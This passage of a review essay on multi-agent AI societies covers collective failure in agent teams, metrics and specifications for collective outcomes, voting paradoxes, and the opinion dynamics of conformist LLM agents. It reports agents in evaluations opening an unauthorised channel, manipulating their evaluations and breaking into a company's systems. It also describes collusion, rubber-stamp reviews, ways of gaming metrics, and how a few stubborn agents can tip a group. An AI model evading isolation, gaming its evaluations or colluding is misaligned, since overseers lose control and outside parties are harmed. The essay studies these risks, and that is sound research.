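The other two tasks were software projects whose results the researchers could measure directly. One team had to build a program that recommended 50 news articles, with as many views and as little misinformation as possible. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so the two aims conflicted. In one pair of runs, misinformation made up 20 per cent of the single agent's list and 88 per cent of the team's. One member of the team had written in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another had written code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither could see the other's work. Putting those articles first would make sense in a queue for human moderators, so the code could look reasonable to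 an agent that knew little about the rest of the project.

The transcripts suggest several causes. Some agents had narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, and did them without considering what the whole proposal was for. Agents that ignored ethics also ignored emails from agents that raised concerns. Other agents noticed that a plan was harmful but were too accommodating to object, so they added warnings and let it go ahead.

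Requiring coding agents to get a colleague's approval for their work did not solve this problem. The reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, a reviewer who had written a more balanced ranking method still approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues conclude that simple review measures are not enough to solve the problem, but they give no separate figures for the effect of review. They also tried 90 versions of the consultancy with different sizes, roles and lines of communication. The structure mattered little compared with the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics.

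The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Sonnet 4 showed a gap much like Opus 4.1's. With Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the second software task, which was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap remained. The two GPT models showed no comparable gap. GPT-4.1 already scored low on its own, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

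These were cooperative teams rather than open societies. Lee and colleagues require, among other properties, that members of a society have their own interests, and these agents had none. The study is therefore good evidence about dividing up work but little evidence about rivalry. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar experiment, in which a team of agents drifted into keeping false records but a single agent in the same scenario did not.

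### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. *Conflict* means that agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them and worse for none. This definition covers wars as well as the public goods game and the overfished lake. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers keep prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that audits of single agents cannot detect it.

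The loan proposal does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The agents miscoordinated over ethics but achieved the client's goal, and their proposal would have harmed borrowers outside the team. An evaluation that checks only whether the agents achieved their goal would miss this harm.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as drivers do in the US, and the other by pulling to the left, as drivers do in India. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. The models are old, but better driving would not help if each model correctly followed a different convention and had no time to find out which one the other was following.

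More capable agents should miscoordinate less often, because they communicate better and predict one another better. The same skills could make conflict and collusion worse, for instance by helping agents to deceive or to hide an agreement. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they deceive one another or cannot agree on a deal. |
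| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group. |
| Selection pressures | Developers and users keep the agents that win, including those that win by behaving badly. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss an exchange that would benefit both because neither can make a believable promise. |
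| Emergent agency | Harmless agents combine into a group with goals or abilities that none of them has. |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents together, or an attack spreads from one agent to the next. |

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) gives a mild example of a feedback loop. Between 9 and 25 identical agents drew on a shared canvas, each in its own square, with no instructions about what the whole picture should look like. In the last phase, they also predicted how the canvas would change and could see how accurate the others' predictions were. Agents copied the best predictors, which made those predictors' choices even easier to predict and kept them at the top. The result was a hierarchy that no agent had aimed for, and it broke up when something unexpected appeared on the canvas.

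The sessions lasted about an hour. The visible ranking may have helped to create the hierarchy, but agents were already imitating some of their peers more than others before Auber introduced the ranking. The hierarchy did no obvious harm, but it shows that agents can start as equals and end up with unequal influence.

Interaction can also change an agent's judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone and in groups. Group discussion made the models more willing to endorse harming someone directly for the greater good. Conformity and the presence of different kinds of agents can change an agent's behaviour too, so even an accurate test of an agent on its own may describe behaviour that disappears when it interacts with others.

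### Would better agents be enough?

Someone who believes in individual alignment can reply that none of these agents was well aligned. An agent that cared about people in general, not just its user's instructions, would consider how its choices affect the whole group. It would contribute to the pot, leave enough fish in the lake and answer the email about predatory lending. On this view, collective failures show how much work remains on individual agents, and treating these failures as a separate problem distracts from that work.

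This argument has a good deal in its favour. In the public goods game, the agents would not need to be saints. Suppose an agent values a unit gained by any other user at a fraction w of a unit gained by its own. Contributing is then worthwhile if

0.3 + 9 × 0.3 × w > 1

An agent will contribute everything once w, the weight it gives each stranger relative to its own user, exceeds about 0.26. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, and Shen and colleagues suspect that extra alignment training was the reason. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole, but even he concedes that no study he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

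Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes alone, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident. If every bad outcome counts as proof that some agent was misaligned, then by definition aligned agents never produce bad outcomes, and no experiment could show otherwise. A fair test therefore requires defining an aligned agent beforehand. Here, it means one that values every person's welfare equally and does the best it can with what it knows.

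Ten such agents solve the public goods game and earn 30 for every user. But in many societies, each user chooses an agent separately. If m agents contribute everything and the rest keep everything, each contributor's user ends with 3m and each of the others with 10 + 3m. Three contributors' users end with 9 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed. A user who replaces a caring agent with a selfish one gains 7, however many others contribute. This is one of the selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues describe, and training the agents well does not remove it. Better agents are a complete solution only for someone who controls every agent.

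In the shrinking lake, one agent could leave to give the other four a chance to survive. Better agents could therefore prevent the collapse, provided people agree that an aligned agent should sacrifice itself. The consultancy most clearly supports the view that better individual agents would prevent bad outcomes, because the agents that ignored ethical concerns had received the emails. The news program supports this view less well, because a more careful coder might have asked what its ranking was for but could not have spotted a contradiction with a document it had never seen.

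Better values do not help in the driving case, because both cars already aim to let the ambulance through. They lack information about each other.

Agents can get stuck with a worse outcome even when they all know the facts. Suppose ten agents use messaging standard A, which is worth 1 unit to each user. Standard B would be worth 2 units to each if everyone used it, but an agent that is alone on its standard gets nothing. The first agent to switch would cut the total from 10 to 9, so an agent that cares only about the total won't switch, even though it knows that B would be better for everyone. The agents could agree to switch on the same day, but they would need a way to communicate and enough trust that the others will switch too.

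Aligning each agent is not enough if alignment means loyalty to the agent's own user, as the public goods game proves without any experiment. If alignment means caring about everyone, it would prevent many of the failures described here, but not those in which agents lack information about one another or cannot act together. Großmann is right that good agents do not guarantee a good society, but existing studies do not show how often a society of such agents would fail.

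In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) describe alignment as a dynamic and social process, rather than something an agent has before it meets others. Agents have to work together well enough to complete their task, respect basic human values, and follow their own users' preferences, and these three requirements depend on each other.

Carichon and colleagues give the example of an earthquake, after which agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company must deliver medical aid. All of them want it delivered, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a plan that suits all four and still neglect people none of them represents. Carichon and colleagues therefore propose *holistic alignment*, which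 requires an agent to fit its objectives to those of the others without sacrificing human well-being or the variety of users' preferences and values.

On this account, an agent that stays the same can become misaligned when its neighbours are replaced, so an operator would have to test again whenever the society's membership changed. Carichon and colleagues argue for this position without running an experiment, but the advice is sensible given what Shen and colleagues found.

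Their definition is too vague to check as it stands. Where no plan satisfies everyone, they recommend considering the *Pareto-optimal* plans, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and using clear metrics to choose among them. In the public goods game, full contribution is Pareto-optimal and gives every user 30. The outcome in which one agent contributes nothing is also Pareto-optimal, and it gives that agent's user 37 and the other nine users 27 each. Choosing between the two also requires a judgement about fairness.

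## Specifying a good collective outcome

A *specification* states which collective outcomes are acceptable, precisely enough that someone can check a run against it. It should include judgements about fairness, like the one in the public goods game. Writing a specification involves several choices, starting with whether the society should resemble real people.

### Realistic or good

Researchers use "alignment" in two senses. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a match with real human behaviour. The match can be individual, where each agent acts like a person, or collective, where the agents' interactions reproduce the patterns of a real society. In the other sense, a simulated society is aligned if its outcome is good, whether or not real people would have produced it.

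The targets of reproducing what people did and reaching a good outcome conflict in a bank panic. Suppose a false rumour led 70 of a small-town bank's hundred depositors to withdraw their savings, and the bank closed. In one simulation of the town, 70 agents withdraw and the bank closes. In another, the agents read the bank's accounts first, five withdraw, and the bank survives. A regulator who wants to know whether deposit insurance would have stopped the panic needs the first simulation, because the second has no panic to stop. A company that plans to let the agents manage its customers' savings should hope for the second and treat the first as a failed test.

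Training may already push language models towards the second target. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports 2,700 simulated ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Agents told to be greedy or selfless almost always chose strategies that fitted the role, but the outcomes still fell short of what the role called for. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning had made the models cooperative. That would be welcome in an agent that negotiates for a customer, but it would make an agent worse at playing a greedy person.

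Anyone who wants realism has to specify the level at which the simulation should match human behaviour, such as the group or the individual. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a networked social dilemma reproduced the collective course of human cooperation without reproducing how individuals responded to their neighbours. Matching an average can also hide differences in behaviour. If a hundred agents each withdraw half their savings, they match the average of a town where 50 people withdrew everything and 50 withdrew nothing. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation among agents than among people.

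Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not only as simulations of human society. A society of trading or purchasing agents has no human society that it ought to match, so its designers have to specify what collective outcome would be good.

### Four numbers for one society

A *social metric* measures one aspect of the collective outcome as a single number, computed from a whole run. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced four such metrics for a game in which agents learn by trial and error to collect apples. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the run ends. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

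For N agents and a run of T steps, the metrics are:

efficiency = (sum of all Rᵢ) / T

equality = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

sustainability = (sum of all tᵢ) / N

peace = (N × T − steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T

Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, and tᵢ is the average time at which it collects rewards. Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 1/N when one of the N agents takes everything. Sustainability is high when agents still collect apples late in the run.

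Peace is the average number of agents in play. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides this by N, the total number of agents, to give a share. If twelve agents play for 1,000 steps and each of 40 hits removes one agent for 25 steps, peace is 11 by the first formula and 0.92 by the second.

The metrics can move in opposite directions within a single society. As Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to harvest faster, they stripped the map of apples, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random. Efficiency and sustainability later recovered, but peace fell because the agents had learned to fire at one another. This kept some of them out of the game and left fewer to overharvest. An operator who tracked only sustainability would have seen an improvement and missed the fighting.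 Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track such a system.

The conflict is easy to see with three agents:

| | Payoffs | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 6, 3, 0 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Society B | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 1 |

In society A, the differences between pairs are 3, 6 and 3. The formula counts each pair twice, for a sum of 24, and divides that by 2 × 3 × 9 = 54. Equality is therefore 1 − 24/54, or 0.56. Society A is better on efficiency and society B on equality, so someone has to choose how much weight to give each metric.

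One way to combine the metrics is to divide the totals by 9, so that the better society on each metric scores 1, and to give efficiency a weight of w and equality a weight of 1 − w. Society A then scores higher if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If the world could have yielded 18 and the operator divides by that instead, w has to be above 8/11, or about 0.73. Multiplying efficiency by equality, as Caftory and colleagues do, favours society B by 6 to 5. Each formula reflects a judgement about how much output is worth giving up for equality, and the payoffs cannot determine which judgement is right.

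The trade-off between efficiency and equality is not always strict. When Caftory and colleagues trained agents for efficiency alone, equality steadily declined in one version of their method. Adding equality to the target made outcomes more equal without reducing efficiency.

Agents can also score well on a metric without achieving what it is meant to measure. They get a perfect equality score if each earns a payoff of only 0.1. Agents that sit idle and then harvest everything in the last hundred steps get a higher sustainability score than agents that harvest steadily. Agents also get a perfect peace score if one of them keeps the others away from the apples by threats alone.

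### Limits and the failures they permit

A weighted score allows a large enough gain on one metric to make up for any loss on another. Where some losses are intolerable, an operator can write a limit instead. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such conditions, with operators like "always" and "at the next step". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example that an agent without authentication never accesses data. The survey also describes a form for systems that involve chance, in which a condition must hold with at least a stated probability. For a society of ten agents, a limit of this kind might be:

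P ≥ 0.95 [always, for 365 days: at least 8 agents are alive]

At least 95 per cent of runs must last a year without the population falling below eight. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that high-probability bounds may be more practical than absolute guarantees for systems as unpredictable as language models.

To check the limit, researchers run the society many times, test the condition on each run and estimate the probability. A smaller permitted probability of failure requires more runs. The method needs no access to the agents' internal workings. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) applies it to a model of economic growth. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used it on a Schelling model in which one agent relied on a language model to classify its neighbours, and found that this agent did not affect how the share of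 satisfied agents changed over time.

The time period matters as much as the probability. A society with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each day has only a 69 per cent chance of surviving a year. To reach 95 per cent, the daily risk has to be below about one in 7,000. If the limit has no end date and the daily risk never falls, collapse is eventually certain.

A limit catches a disaster that a good average would hide, but it does not distinguish between outcomes on the same side of the limit. A thriving society and a miserable one both pass if each has eight survivors, and the permitted 5 per cent of failures may include total extinction. Some limits are also hard to express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that basic temporal logic can require an alarm within a set number of steps but cannot cap a rate over a rolling window, because it cannot do arithmetic. A limit such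 as "Thefts stay below 2 per cent of transactions in any 30 days" therefore needs a more expressive language.

A society can meet a prohibition by doing nothing. One world in *Emergence World*, whose agents all ran on GPT-5-mini, had hardly any crime, but its agents cast no votes and all ten died. The usual remedy is to pair each prohibition with a requirement that something happen, such as every agent eating each day. The requirement also has to capture what makes an outcome good. In Schelling's segregation model, every agent ends up content, so a segregated society would meet a requirement that all agents be content.

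### Benchmarks and bands

Some harms can be detected only by comparing outcomes. Suppose two firms each pay 10 to make a unit of the same product, and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. In a *Cournot market*, each firm chooses its quantity without knowing the other's choice. The market is in *equilibrium* when neither firm could gain by changing only its own quantity. Here, that happens when each firm sells 30 units at a price of 40. If the firms acted together as a monopoly, they would sell a total of 45 units at a price of 55. A price of 49 is therefore 60 per cent of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

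Distance from a reference equilibrium can reveal collusion even if the agents never message each other about it. *Institutional AI* scores simulated Cournot markets by excess specialisation and excess concentration, both signs that firms have divided the markets between them.

The weakness of this approach is that an equilibrium need not be good. In the public goods game, a society where nobody contributes is at zero distance from the equilibrium. The messaging example has two equilibria, one for each standard, so the operator has to choose one as the reference. Agents may also be able to change the reference. If the two firms claim that a unit costs them 25, the calculated equilibrium price rises to 50, and their price of 49 looks competitive.

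A scorecard sets an acceptable band for each of several indicators, so it can reject both extremes. Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators in *Emergence World*. One is the share of votes in favour of proposals, for which they consider 55 to 85 per cent healthy. Below that range they suspect gridlock, and above it rubber-stamping. The agents in the Claude world voted in favour 98 per cent of the time, yet all ten survived, they committed no crimes, and they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. Their approval rate could mean either that they settled their differences before voting or that they were too agreeable to object.

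Agents could easily get into the band without any real disagreement. If ten agents appoint two of them to vote against everything, 80 per cent of votes are in favour, and every proposal still passes because it needs only 70 per cent.

The result also depends on which agents the calculation includes. Akkil and colleagues compute inequality only among survivors, and regard a Gini coefficient below 0.40 as a good sign if agents also transfer enough money to one another. Suppose five agents have 10 units each and five have nothing. The Gini coefficient is 0.50. If the five poor agents starve, it falls to 0, so their deaths move the society into the acceptable range. Counting the dead as agents with nothing would prevent this, as would reading the coefficient alongside the number of survivors, which Akkil and colleagues also report.

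A scorecard can show that a society does well in one respect and badly in another, but only if it includes both. When two societies each fail a different band, the scorecard does not determine which is better.

### Requiring real dissent

The two appointed dissenters succeed because the band measures the outcome of a vote, not how the agents reached their decisions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes requirements on the process and works them out for a scientific community of AI agents. Reviewers must record their judgements before they see anyone else's. They must also come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, because copies of one model may share the same errors, which would make their agreement weak evidence. Authors can appeal to someone independent, and later criticism can change the standing of a published claim.

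Such requirements can catch a failure that good results would hide. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they achieved results that isolated agents probably could not have. They also organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation system. Judged only on results, these agents might have been rated highly, but under a properly monitored isolation requirement they would have failed at the first message.

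Good procedure does not guarantee a good outcome. In Rehm's shrinking lake, almost every group that could make laws still starved or collapsed. Agents can also follow a procedure without making a real effort. Törnberg warns that agents who earn the right to publish by reviewing others may write superficial reviews or collude, and suggests reviewing the reviews. Compulsory review had already achieved little among Shen and colleagues' coding agents. A stricter standard would require that objections sometimes change decisions, which an operator could test by replaying a decision with the objection removed.

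An operator can combine several forms in one specification. For a fishery with five agents, it might first require that no agent starves within twelve rounds in at least 95 per cent of runs. Among the arrangements that meet this requirement and keep equality above 0.8, the operator would choose the one with the largest total catch. Because the starvation requirement is applied first, a larger catch could not compensate for too many runs with a death. The specification would also require agents to record their view of each new law before discussing it.

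### Combining many people's judgements

The 95 per cent and the 0.8 are judgements, and it is doubtful whether the agents should make them. Lee and colleagues cite work in which language models allocating resources over a long period often favoured efficiency over equality. If such agents chose the weights, their training would in effect determine how much equality counts. Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over a society's purposes and acceptable risks, and must answer to those affected. This leaves open how to combine the views of people who disagree.

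Suppose three users rank an efficient society, an equal one and a peaceful one:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | Efficient | Equal | Peaceful |
| User 2 | Equal | Peaceful | Efficient |
| User 3 | Peaceful | Efficient | Equal |

Two of the three users prefer the efficient outcome to the equal one, two prefer the equal outcome to the peaceful one, and two prefer the peaceful outcome to the efficient one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle even though each user's ranking is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

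The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule avoids the difficulty entirely. Suppose there are at least three options, and people may rank them in any order. *Arrow's theorem* states that no rule can always turn their rankings into one consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must put X above Y. Second, the collective order of X and Y must depend only on how each person ranks those two. Third, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

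A points system shows the effect of giving up the second condition. Five users each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the societies efficient, equal, peaceful, and two rank them equal, peaceful, efficient. The equal society wins by 7 points to 6. If the last two users then move the peaceful society to the bottom, without changing their order for the other two, the efficient society wins by 8 to 7. Users, or agents voting for them, could therefore change the winner by misreporting what they think of an option that has no chance of winning.

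An operator who imposes personal weights on everyone avoids all this, but only by acting as Arrow's dictator.

Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, provided the number of voters is odd and each voter likes a rate less the further it is above or below their favourite. The theorem does not show that every vote produces a cycle or that all voting rules are equally bad. It applies to rankings, which do not record how strongly people feel. If people's gains can be compared on a common scale, an operator can add them up, as the efficiency metric does, but has to defend the assumption that a unit is worth the same to everyone.

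People who disagree can sometimes settle on a shared objective in practice too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people played a small economic game and voted on ways to redistribute the proceeds. The experimenters trained neural networks to predict the votes and used the predictions to find a policy that won a majority among new participants, although winning a majority does not make a policy just.

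### One objective or many norms

One argument for a single explicit objective is that large systems already have objectives. Caftory and colleagues point out that social media platforms shape collective behaviour by maximising engagement. People could at least inspect and debate an explicit target such as welfare, fairness or sustainability. An explicit target is also practical, because an operator cannot compare two designs without some standard for which result is better.

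A more ambitious version holds that there is a correct objective to discover. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. On this view, moral disagreements come from errors, ignorance or too little reflection, and would fade under ideal conditions. The appeal is that a very powerful AI system would then have a firmer target than its builders' opinions.

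Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people would come to agree. They point to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. Fairness, for example, can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and each leads to a different economy. A system built around one of these meanings may force it on people who hold another. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which people can accept without sharing one another's values. They therefore want AI systems to take account of their context, and communities to shape the norms of the systems they use. They also want those norms to adapt through feedback, and many overlapping bodies to share authority.

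This is a strong argument against claiming to have found humanity's true goal, but a weaker one against an operator who openly adopts an objective as a provisional compromise. Caftory and colleagues concede that fixed metrics may be inadequate where goals are ambiguous, changing or contested, so the two sides are closer on this point than they appear.

Defenders of a single objective can answer that local norms may be terrible, and Leibo and colleagues agree. In the 2024 paper, they note that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that present-day norms leave women with more of the unrewarding tasks at work. They also warn that norms among machines could drift away from human values if people had no means of showing disapproval. The 2025 paper responds to the charge of relativism by arguing that researchers can rigorously study how societies learn, adapt and resolve conflicts, even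 though norms differ. It also allows for widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, but treats this as a principle that people defend rather than a timeless truth. This gives an operator some grounds for intervening, but it does not settle what to do about a norm that is stable, peaceful and unjust.

Another objection is that everyone can agree on survival. Leibo and colleagues respond that agreement ends once the goal becomes concrete, because people then have to decide what sacrifices are acceptable, who should make them and which parts of human life are essential to preserve. The shrinking lake case supports this response, since every agent there needed fish and they disagreed over who should leave. But people who disagree about how to prevent starvation can still agree that a run in which everyone starves has failed.

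A society with many local norms also needs some check on their combined effect. Suppose two villages share the original lake, with its 100 units of fish and a stock that doubles between rounds. Each village has its own idea of fairness and keeps to its own rule of taking 30 units a round. Together they leave 40 units after the first round and 20 after the second, and empty the lake in the third. Leibo and colleagues' overlapping authorities could include one for the whole lake. It would need to limit the total catch, such as to 50 units a round, and the villages would have to keep to that limit even if they never agreed on how to divide the fish fairly.

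## Predicting the collective outcome from tests on single agents

Anyone who knows the two villages' fishing rules can work out that the lake will be empty in the third round, without running the simulation. Language-model agents come with no such rule, but researchers can measure one by giving an agent the same choice many times and recording how often it picks each option. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that this is harder with people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. A language model that receives the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a society. If the tests cover every situation an agent can face in the society, researchers can calculate the collective outcome from the test results.

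### One agent facing a majority

The simplest case is a group whose members each hold one of two opinions, A or B, and can see what everyone else holds. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of this kind. At each step, their program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. A single number describes the state of such a group:

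m = (number holding A − number holding B) / number of agents

The value of m runs from −1, when all agents hold B, to 1, when all agents hold A. De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often an agent chose A at different values of m. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results followed the same S-shaped curve, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

In those tests, the agents had no reason to prefer either opinion. In 2026, researchers extended the method to questions on which models have leanings of their own. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs, mostly in groups of 50. Each agent saw the others' opinions in shuffled order beside random names, and had no memory of its own earlier choices. The researchers fitted this curve to the answers:

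P(m) = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks A when the balance of opinion is m, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent picks A with probability 1/2, and the higher β is, the more sharply its choice follows the majority. The number h is the agent's own leaning, positive if it favours A. Because the formula adds h to m, an agent with h = 0.2 in an evenly split group behaves like an agent with no leaning in a group where 60 per cent hold A.

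Here is how often two invented agents choose A. Both have a leaning of 0.2, but they differ in conformity.

| Share of the group holding A | Agent with β = 2 | Agent with β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% |
| A quarter | 23% | 29% |
| Half | 69% | 65% |
| All | 99% | 97% |

Of these two agents, only the first can make up a group that stays on B for a very long time. An examiner testing them individually could easily take them for the same agent. If anything, the first seems to favour A more, since it picks A more often when the group is evenly split.

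### When a group stays stuck

If every agent updates while the balance is m, a share P(m) will hold A and the rest will hold B. The new balance is P(m) − (1 − P(m)), which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group is at rest when updating leaves the balance where it was:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose the agents lean towards A, so that h is positive, but most of them currently hold B. Write the balance as m = −x, with x between 0 and 1. Solving for h gives

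h = x − artanh(x)/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The group can rest on B only if some value of x satisfies this equation. When β is above 1, the right-hand side rises from zero, reaches a peak and falls again, so there is a largest leaning that it can match. The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 1/[β(1 − x²)], which is zero when x equals s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting s into the equation gives the height of the peak:

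h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

Below this boundary, conformity can hold the group to an opinion its members lean against. Above it, the group has no stable state on the B side and drifts to A. If β is 1 or less, the right-hand side is never above zero, so even a slight leaning prevails.

At β = 2, s is about 0.71 and h_c about 0.27. At β = 1.5, they are about 0.58 and 0.14. A leaning of 0.2 towards A is therefore enough to move the group at β = 1.5 away from B, but not the group at β = 2. If everyone starts on B, the β = 2 group settles with about 94 per cent still on B. In the β = 1.5 group, a few agents pick A, which makes A slightly more attractive to the others. If every agent updates once a round, A has a majority by the tenth round.

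The first group also has an unstable resting point, where about 71 per cent hold B. This is a *tipping point*: with a larger majority for B the group moves towards 94 per cent, and with a smaller one it goes over to A. An evenly split group would therefore normally end up on A, and it takes a strong initial majority or an outside push to trap it on B. (In a group of 50, chance would also free it eventually, though perhaps not within any run that an operator could afford.)

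By this calculation, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap a group running on Gemma 3 27B. The figure was about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and were at risk on fewer pairs. These figures are the shares of pairs for which a stuck state exists, and they do not measure how often a group would fall into one. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but changed β and h enough that a pair could cross the boundary.

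The researchers call a group misaligned when it is stuck on an opinion its members would not favour without social pressure. This definition does not depend on human values. If a model leaned towards climate scepticism and a group of its copies got stuck on accepting climate science, the group would count as misaligned. To use the method for safety, an operator has to decide separately which of the two opinions is acceptable.

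### Tipping points and collective memory

An attacker can supply the push by adding stubborn agents that always support B. The ordinary agents respond to the balance of opinion in the whole group, including the newcomers. With z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, that balance is

M = (m − z) / (1 + z)

and the ordinary agents come to rest where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. As z grows, the resting point on the A side weakens and finally disappears, and the group goes over to B.

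If 50 of the more conformist agents (β = 2, h = 0.2) have agreed on A, about 20 stubborn agents are enough to move them to B. When the stubborn agents leave, the group stays on B because its leaning towards A is below h_c, whereas a group with β = 1.5 would return to A unaided. Moving the β = 2 group back takes only two or three stubborn supporters of A, because the agents' own leaning now helps.

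The researchers tested this with real models. They added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn agents, and the group returned to its original opinion after those were removed. The calculation accounts for both results, because only the first pair of opinions was inside the boundary.

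The ordinary agents had no memory and nobody retrained them, so the only record of the group's history was the opinions its members showed one another. Restarting the agents one at a time would not undo the change, because each restarted agent would see the same majority and probably join it.

In a further test, the researchers moved step by step from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back. Groups switched opinion at a different point in each direction. Part of this difference could be delay, because the groups had only 50 steps to settle after each change. Across the nine models, the switching points matched the calculated ones well. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10 per cent of the population were enough to switch its opinion. Even fewer might be enough if they posted more often than the others, because an agent responds to the opinions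 it sees, not to how many agents hold them.

### Agents that remember

The calculation so far depends on agents that see everyone and remember nothing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies agents that see only one partner at a time and remember their last few meetings. In its *naming game*, the program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt does not mention a larger group, but groups of 24 agents still came to agree on a single name, usually within 15 rounds.

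The groups also favoured some names over others, even when the agents had shown no preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in the model Llama 3.1 70B, which had to choose between the letters Q and M. It chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first interaction and 48.7 per cent in its second, neither significantly different from 50 per cent. In the third, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

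After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a first mismatch it almost always switched. After two mismatches in a row, agents favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The extra choices of M led to more matches on M, which made the next agents more likely to choose it too.

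Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of agents with an empty memory, which is how most examiners would test them. But the single agent already had the asymmetry and showed it once given the right history. This suggests that the remedy is to test single agents more thoroughly.

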